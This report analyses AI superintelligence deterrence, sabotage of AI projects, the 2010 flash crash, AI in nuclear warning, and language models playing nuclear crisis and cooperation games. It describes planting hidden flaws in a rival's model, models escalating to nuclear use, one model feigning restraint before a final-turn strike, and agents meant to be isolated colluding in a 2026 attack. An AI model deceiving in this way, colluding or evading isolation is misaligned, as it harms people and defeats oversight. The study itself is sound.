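Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies would be watching the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on better algorithms and more efficient use of data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than its American rivals.

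Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or it might fail to notice a new kind of model and not act until it was too late.

Both mistakes weaken the threat. As an invented example, suppose that a country gets 0 if it stays below the line, gains 10 if it crosses undisturbed, and loses 5 if its rival sabotages it. In Schelling's notation for warning systems, *R* is the chance that the rival recognises a real crossing and sabotages it, and *B* is the chance that the rival sabotages the country on a false alarm. Crossing the line is worth 10(1 − *R*) − 5*R*, and staying below it is worth −5*B*.

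| *R* | *B* | Crossing the line | Staying below it | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 percent | −3.5 | −0.5 | Yes |
| 60 percent | 10 percent | 1 | −0.5 | No |
| 90 percent | 80 percent | −3.5 | −4 | No |

In the last case the rival catches nearly every crossing but attacks so readily that the country gains nothing by behaving well.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is true, but intelligence errors matter more if governments have prepared to attack based on their spies' reports. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it cannot detect, and it would need the inspections to detect it. A spy who can tell how far a project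 has got may also be able to steal it.

### Whether sabotage would work

The largest AI projects look vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja note that these projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and too hot to put underground easily. Security at most companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Critics mostly doubt that the damage would last. Abecassis points out that engineers watch a training run closely and can restart it from the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. He admits the sample is small. Mazarr, in *Promoting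 Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

However, a saboteur might not need to destroy anything. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or just claim to have done so, which might make the Pentagon afraid to use it. Restoring a backup would be little help if nobody knew when the tampering began.

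Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, made the objection that seems hardest to answer. A country that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well try. With the numbers above, if sabotage took away only the advance, crossing the line would be worth 10(1 − *R*). That is 1 even when the rival catches 90 percent of crossings, compared with 0 for holding back. To deter such a country, the rival would have to threaten something besides the project, and that brings both closer to war.

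Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even if it failed to stop the project. The threat could steer a determined rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection. A rival that ignored every warning would also reveal its intentions.

A state that sabotages a rival's AI programme also risks retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore rather risk American dominance than nuclear war.

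Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would use sabotage to delay the American project by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen. These are one person's guesses, and the result rises to 39 percent if each is 10 points higher and falls to 15 percent if each is 10 points lower.

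### Schelling's condition applied to AI

Arnold fears a spiral in which each country expects the other to attack if it thinks superintelligence is close, and so decides to attack first. Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold's spiral follows the same logic as the burglar story. In Schelling's model, that logic is not enough by itself to make two well-informed governments attack.

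In Schelling's surprise-attack game, neither side should attack as long as *P* < 1 − *h*. The following application to AI is this report's own illustration, and its numbers are invented.

An attack here is a surprise campaign of sabotage against the other country's AI programme. Peace, with both programmes running, is worth 1 to each country. A country that cripples its rival's programme while keeping its own intact gets *h*, and the rival gets −*h*. *P* is the chance that the other country attacks even though it would be better off with peace. That country might believe a false report of a recursion, or one of its cyber units might exceed the government's orders. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a country that expected covert sabotage could mistake such a failure for an attack.

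| What a surprise campaign achieves | *h* | Hold back as long as *P* is below |
|---|---|---|
| A delay that the rival makes up within weeks | 0.1 | 90 percent |
| A useful lead for a year or so | 0.5 | 50 percent |
| A lead that will probably be permanent | 0.95 | 5 percent |

The limit in the last row is still too high if the victim would lose more than the attacker gains. If permanent domination by the rival were worth −10, the limit would be about 0.5 percent, and few governments could be that sure of each other.

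If the critics are right that engineers could repair the damage quickly, MAIM is a weak deterrent, but neither country gains much by attacking first. If data centres are as fragile as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, sabotage is a more serious threat and attacking first is more tempting.

Schelling's game leaves out the main motive for sabotaging an AI project, which is to stop a rival from becoming dominant merely by finishing it. A missile, by contrast, does no damage until someone launches it. Suppose being dominated would do a country 100 units of harm, and sabotage would do it 10 through retaliation and risk of war. If sabotage has a 30 percent chance of preventing domination, it is worthwhile once the chance that the rival is about to become dominant exceeds 10/(0.3 × 100), or 33 percent. If sabotage works 90 percent of the time, the threshold falls to 11 percent. A government with better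 methods of sabotage can make a more credible threat, but it also has reason to act on weaker evidence, and so on more false alarms.

Several facts would decide which side of the limit the two countries are on.

| | Stable side | Unstable side |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from sabotage | Engineers repair it within weeks | The programme loses a year or more |
| Value of a lead | Rivals soon catch up by copying or theft | A few months' lead becomes permanent |
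| Time to check a warning | Months | Days |
| What each side can see | Inspectors can tell automated research from ordinary use | Governments have only chip counts and spies' reports |

Analysts disagree about how much time a government would have. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months to years to produce superintelligence. Arnold takes seriously the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario, in which it takes minutes, hours or days. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so that no single moment gives either side total superiority. With months to spare, a government could question a report, look for a second source and call the rival government, none of which was practical for an American president with 12 minutes.

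The rivalry between the United States and China is probably stable for now. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was only about six months behind the United States in AI, and Mazarr finds that neither government seems to expect a sudden decisive defeat. But governments act on what they believe, and a single alarming intelligence report could change their beliefs faster than the technology changes.

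### What could play the part of a second-strike force

In the nuclear standoff, each side's cities are exposed while its submarines are safe. Exposed cities make a government cautious, but exposed missiles invite an attack, as Wohlstetter warned about Thor and Jupiter. A data centre is like a city if it runs services that its owner depends on, because its vulnerability gives the owner a reason to avoid a fight. If it is about to produce a superintelligence, it is more like an exposed missile, and the rival has a reason to strike at once. A data centre could change from one kind of target to the other when its operators started a different program.

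Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because guaranteed retaliation kept the peace during the Cold War, not a constant threat of pre-emption. He wants the two countries to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to hide, disperse and harden their systems so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War to argue for a more resilient AI industry. In Schelling's terms, both proposals lower *h*.

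Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy protection as a sign of hostile intentions. They have a point, because an AI project that survives an attack might go on to produce the dominance its rivals feared. A submarine that survives can retaliate, but it does not stop the other side's submarines from retaliating too. However, leaving data centres exposed so that foreign governments can look in also helps thieves, even though *Superintelligence Strategy* also aimed to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

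Copying might provide some of the security of a second-strike force. A country that could steal or reproduce its rival's best model within months would have less to fear from falling behind. Delaney doubts that this would be enough for China, which might not have the chips to compete even with the same model.

Nuclear deterrence, which already exists, is the best candidate for limiting what a country would lose by falling behind in AI. According to an interview published by 80,000 Hours, states have long found it difficult to impose their will on nuclear-armed rivals. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to change this, because governments can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every weapon might still leave dozens. If so, a country that lost the AI race would be poorer and weaker, but its rival could not safely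 conquer it. In the sabotage example, if being dominated meant a loss of 20 instead of 100, sabotage with a 30 percent chance of success would never justify the loss of 10 from attempting it.

Nuclear weapons give less protection against a slow loss of economic and political power, because a threat to start a nuclear war over such a loss would be hard to believe. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, China would have reason to doubt its second-strike force before the United States doubted its own, because China's arsenal is much smaller.

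## AI systems in warning, crises and shared dilemmas

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Automated trading programs had reacted to one another faster than people could step in. The official account of this "flash crash" is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities markets. The programs were far simpler than today's AI, but the crash is a well-documented case of machines triggering one another's actions.

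### The flash crash, step by step

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt that day. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy it had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. Two minutes later a mutual fund began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned.

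The fund used a program that kept its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed, and the sale took 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the fund had placed some orders by hand and used programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell.

The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon started selling too, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the fund's program sold faster as volume rose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts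 back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000, the program sells 3,600, although no new buyer has appeared.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent |
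| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that high-frequency traders followed the same trading pattern during the crash as in the three days before it. Prices could therefore collapse without a malfunction in these traders' programs. Together, the high-frequency traders and slower intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

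### Two kinds of pause

The E-mini exchange had an automatic safeguard that stopped trading when orders threatened to push the price too far at once. During the halt, traders could send, change or withdraw orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then reopened with an auction, as it did every morning.

The five-second halt seems to have worked. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt and must have sold the other 40,000 in roughly the six minutes after it. Prices rose during those six minutes even though the program was selling about two and a half times as fast as before, so the market could evidently absorb the sale once buyers had returned. Low prices might have brought them back without the halt, but the timing makes that less likely.

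Pauses had the opposite effect in the market for individual shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were right. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Each firm had good reason to stop trading, but when many did so at once, some shares were left with hardly any buyers. A few sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholders that dealers post at absurd prices to meet a formal requirement to quote.

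This part of the crash looks like a collective action problem. Most firms would have preferred a market in which everyone stayed, but a firm that kept buying while the others withdrew could have lost a great deal. The exchange's halt avoided this problem by stopping everyone at once, so no firm had to go first.

Nuclear rivals have no authority above them that can halt both sides, as an exchange can halt trading. After the market closed, the exchanges and a financial industry regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at extreme prices, but nuclear rivals can't undo their mistakes in this way. Individual shares recovered as people checked their data and returned to the market, but this took about 15 minutes, slightly longer than an American president would have to decide on a launch.

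### AI in nuclear warning

Armed forces already use AI for logistics, intelligence analysis and advice to commanders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) expects its use to spread to choosing targets, judging how a crisis might escalate and communicating with the other side, though perhaps not to launching nuclear weapons.

The American government publishes little about AI in its nuclear command system. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said AI could help process data faster and give leaders more time, but that it must never make the decision. Used this way, AI would help produce the information a president sees in the 30-second briefing.

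There is a good case for this kind of help. In June 1980, officers noticed that the satellites showed no launches and that the missile counts on different screens were inconsistent. A computer could make those comparisons within a second for every alert, including the routine ones that tired officers might check carelessly. The time saved could give the president longer to decide.

The main difficulty is that there is no record of a real nuclear attack that an AI could learn from. Engineers would have to train it on simulations, which contain only the attacks and faults that somebody thought of. The moon, a test scenario and a 46-cent chip caused false alarms because nobody had anticipated them. A system that combines satellite and radar data would also operate at the point where false attack data entered in 1979 and 1980. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues,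 2025) lists failures shared by similar systems among the dangers of using many AIs together. If one model interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, agreement between them would be much weaker evidence of an attack, as in the Bayes example with a shared fault.

Cutting false alarms could raise the risk of a mistaken launch if officers came to trust the remaining alarms more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system produces 1,000 false alarms over some period and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a launch. The expected number of mistaken launches is 0.1. An AI that removes nine out of ten false alarms leaves 100, but if officers' greater trust gives each one a 1 in 500 chance of causing a launch, the expected number rises to 0.2. The improvement is worth having only if officers can still check the sensors without relying on the AI.

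It is also unclear who would get the time that AI saves. James Johnson, whose 2023 book Payne cites, argued that AI could shorten the time for decisions and make each side's signals harder to read. If both sides use faster analysis to respond sooner to each other's movements, neither president will have more time to decide.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

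The joint statement is narrower than the American policy because it does not mention the information behind the decision. A president who ordered a launch because an AI had misread radar data would have kept the promise made in Lima. Gronlund found the same gap in the American defence of high alert. Neither government can inspect the other's software to check that it is keeping the promise. Russia was not a party to the joint statement.

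Still, the statement rules out a machine that launches by itself, and both governments lost little by giving that up. A ban on any AI in the warning system would be harder to define, because there is no clear line between ordinary signal processing and AI, and it might also remove tools that catch mistakes.

### Threats that carry themselves out

The best argument for an automatic system is deterrence. An enemy might hope that a shocked leader would not retaliate, but could not hope for that from a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in survey experiments in 2025. According to Payne's summary, they found that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them.

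The same lack of control can leave the owner bound to a mistaken commitment. Hammond and colleagues list rigid and mistaken commitments among the risks of advanced AI, and recommend research on limiting the power to make them. Soviet leaders planned to hold back if a single explosion looked like an accident, and they left a person in charge of Perimeter. An automatic version would have held back in that case only if its designers had foreseen it.

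A rough calculation shows how reliable such a machine would need to be. If automatic retaliation cut the yearly chance of a deliberate attack from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, it would have to launch by mistake less than once every 2,000 years, on average, to make the country safer. To be 95 percent confident of that from experience alone, engineers would have to run it for about 6,000 years without an error. They could test it faster in simulations, but simulations have the weakness already described.

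The calculation also considers only one machine. If two rivals each set a machine to respond to the other's alert with a higher one, a false alarm on either side could push both to their highest alert level before anyone found the fault. In November 1983 a person, Perroots, stopped such a cycle of rising alerts.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun to test how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave when they play governments. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run simulations of eight fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, rarely, used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, and critics could reasonably blame the results on the models' limited reasoning.

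Payne repeated the exercise with much stronger models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once.

Each turn, a model first assessed the situation and predicted the other side's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value but showed the models only its description. Nuclear alerts and other signals began at 125, the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450 and threats of a strategic attack at 850. All-out nuclear war had a value of 1,000.

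| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 0 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 6 of 8 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 |
| Reached 450 or higher | 64 percent | 86 percent | 79 percent |
| Reached 850 or higher | 36 percent | 64 percent | 29 percent |
| Reached all-out war | 14 percent | Never | 7 percent |

At least one side reached 450 in 95 percent of the games. Payne describes this as tactical nuclear use, but the count seems to include some threats. Claude described one choice at 850 as staying below actual nuclear use, so a weapon may have gone off in fewer than 95 percent of the games.

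After one model took an action at the nuclear level, the opposing model lowered its own level only 25 percent of the time. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

Deadlines made the largest difference to GPT-5.2. Without a deadline, it was restrained and lost every game against the other models. Its typical peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. In one game, it acted mostly with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini came to predict that this would continue. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear strike on the last turn it played.

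Payne concedes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. To separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, researchers would have to run the same scenario with and without a deadline. Still, the result shows that a model's restraint in one test does not guarantee restraint in another.

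### Wars that began by accident

In Payne's game, each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew it was an accident. At 10 percent a turn, the chance of at least one accident in ten such turns is 65 percent. Accidents happened in 86 percent of the games.

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through an accident. In the game where it struck on its last turn, it had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign, which it called "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule raised this to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

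GPT-5.2's result resembles Schram's model, in which neither side would start a nuclear war on purpose but both accept some risk of one. The frequency of these wars isn't evidence about the real world, because Payne set the accident rate. But the wars do show that a model that won't choose an outcome can still cause it by accident when it chooses something close to it.

### What the rules rewarded

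The game gave players strong reasons to escalate. Territory shifted towards whichever side had taken the more severe action, and a five-point lead won the game immediately. A side that conceded lost ground and got nothing in return. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn, so a side that struck alone could win before the other side responded.

That leaves out most of what a second-strike force does. A real government that destroyed its rival's army would still have to fear the rival's submarines the next day, but in a game that ends on turn 20, a player that is certain to lose on points has little reason not to gamble on turn 19. The models may therefore have played sensibly by the rules they had. This would make the results weaker evidence for Payne's suggestion that the models might lack some human fear of nuclear weapons.

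The prompts probably also influenced the models' behaviour. They described one leader as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, and some included a warning that an opportunity might not come again. Claude repeated that phrase when it justified a nuclear threat. Payne answers that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, which shows that the prompts did not fully determine the outcome. But this does not show how the models would have behaved if both leaders had been cautious.

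One comparison suggests that the rules don't explain all of the escalation. In a scenario about the credibility of an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to 850 and finished in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, although one of them was slowly losing territory. The incentives were the same, so the players' dispositions made the difference. This is encouraging for people who hope to make AI agents safe together. But GPT-5.2 also lost every game without a deadline against a different model because of its restraint, so a government that chose its AI adviser by how often it won would not have picked GPT-5.2.

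There are other reasons the simulation may not predict how governments would use these systems. A model could treat a fictional war as a game and give different advice about a real one. Officials would decide whether to act on its advice before any weapon was used, and 21 games are too few to measure how often rare events happen. Newer models have since replaced all three models in the simulation.

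### Whether AI agents cooperate

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents want and what people want from them.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They choose actions that don't fit together |
| Conflict | Partly different | They miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none |
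| Collusion | Competing | They cooperate where people wanted them to compete |

High alert would count as conflict here even if neither government wished the other any harm, because each put its own country's safety first.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrate miscoordination with a driving test. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in only 2. Either rule would have worked if both had followed it. The researchers expect such failures to become rarer as AIs get better at communicating, except when they have no time to do so.

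More capable agents will not necessarily be better at avoiding conflict, because an agent that understands its rival better can also exploit it better. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's models exploited partners that cooperated, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when doing so ruined them. Anthropic's model adapted to its opponent.

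Repetition matters because a player that defects in one round can lose its partner's cooperation in later rounds. If a single defection ends cooperation for good, then with the payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 used earlier, cooperating is worthwhile when each round has at least a 50 percent chance of being followed by another. In a final round that chance is zero, which may partly explain why deadlines were so dangerous in the nuclear games.

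Larger groups face a similar problem when they share a resource. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) had five copies of a language model fish the same simulated lake for up to 12 months. The lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains at the end of a month doubles, up to that limit. If each copy takes 10 tons a month, the stock recovers every time and each copy catches 120 tons in a year. If each tries to take 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two. The third month's catch empties the lake, and each copy ends with a total of only 32 tons.

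Most of the models destroyed the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54 percent of runs. They did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. These results are from 2024, and stronger models may well do the arithmetic better. But a model that understands the arithmetic still has a reason to take an extra ton if it expects the others to.

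There is less evidence on assurance games. Lorè and Heydari (2024) tested three older models on four games, including the stag hunt, and framed each game in different ways, such as a diplomatic summit or a conversation between friends. The framing changed how the models played, especially GPT-3.5, even though the payoffs stayed the same. That sensitivity could help or harm in a game that depends on trust. For example, a prompt that describes the other side as an enemy might produce the distrust that keeps both sides on alert.

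These experiments support the second step of Hendrycks's argument, that AI agents will get into situations where their choices together produce a bad outcome. They are weaker evidence for agents that all have good objectives, because each model in the fishery was looking after its own catch. Hammond and colleagues reach the same conclusion as Hendrycks by a different argument, arguing that an AI that faithfully serves its owner will inherit its owner's conflicts.

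The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were meant to be isolated from one another, but they acted together. This is closer to collusion than to the trap of high alert, because the agents cooperated successfully and harmed other people, not themselves. The remedies for the two problems can conflict. The fishing agents needed a way to talk to one another, while an operator worried about collusion would want to cut such channels or at least watch them closely.
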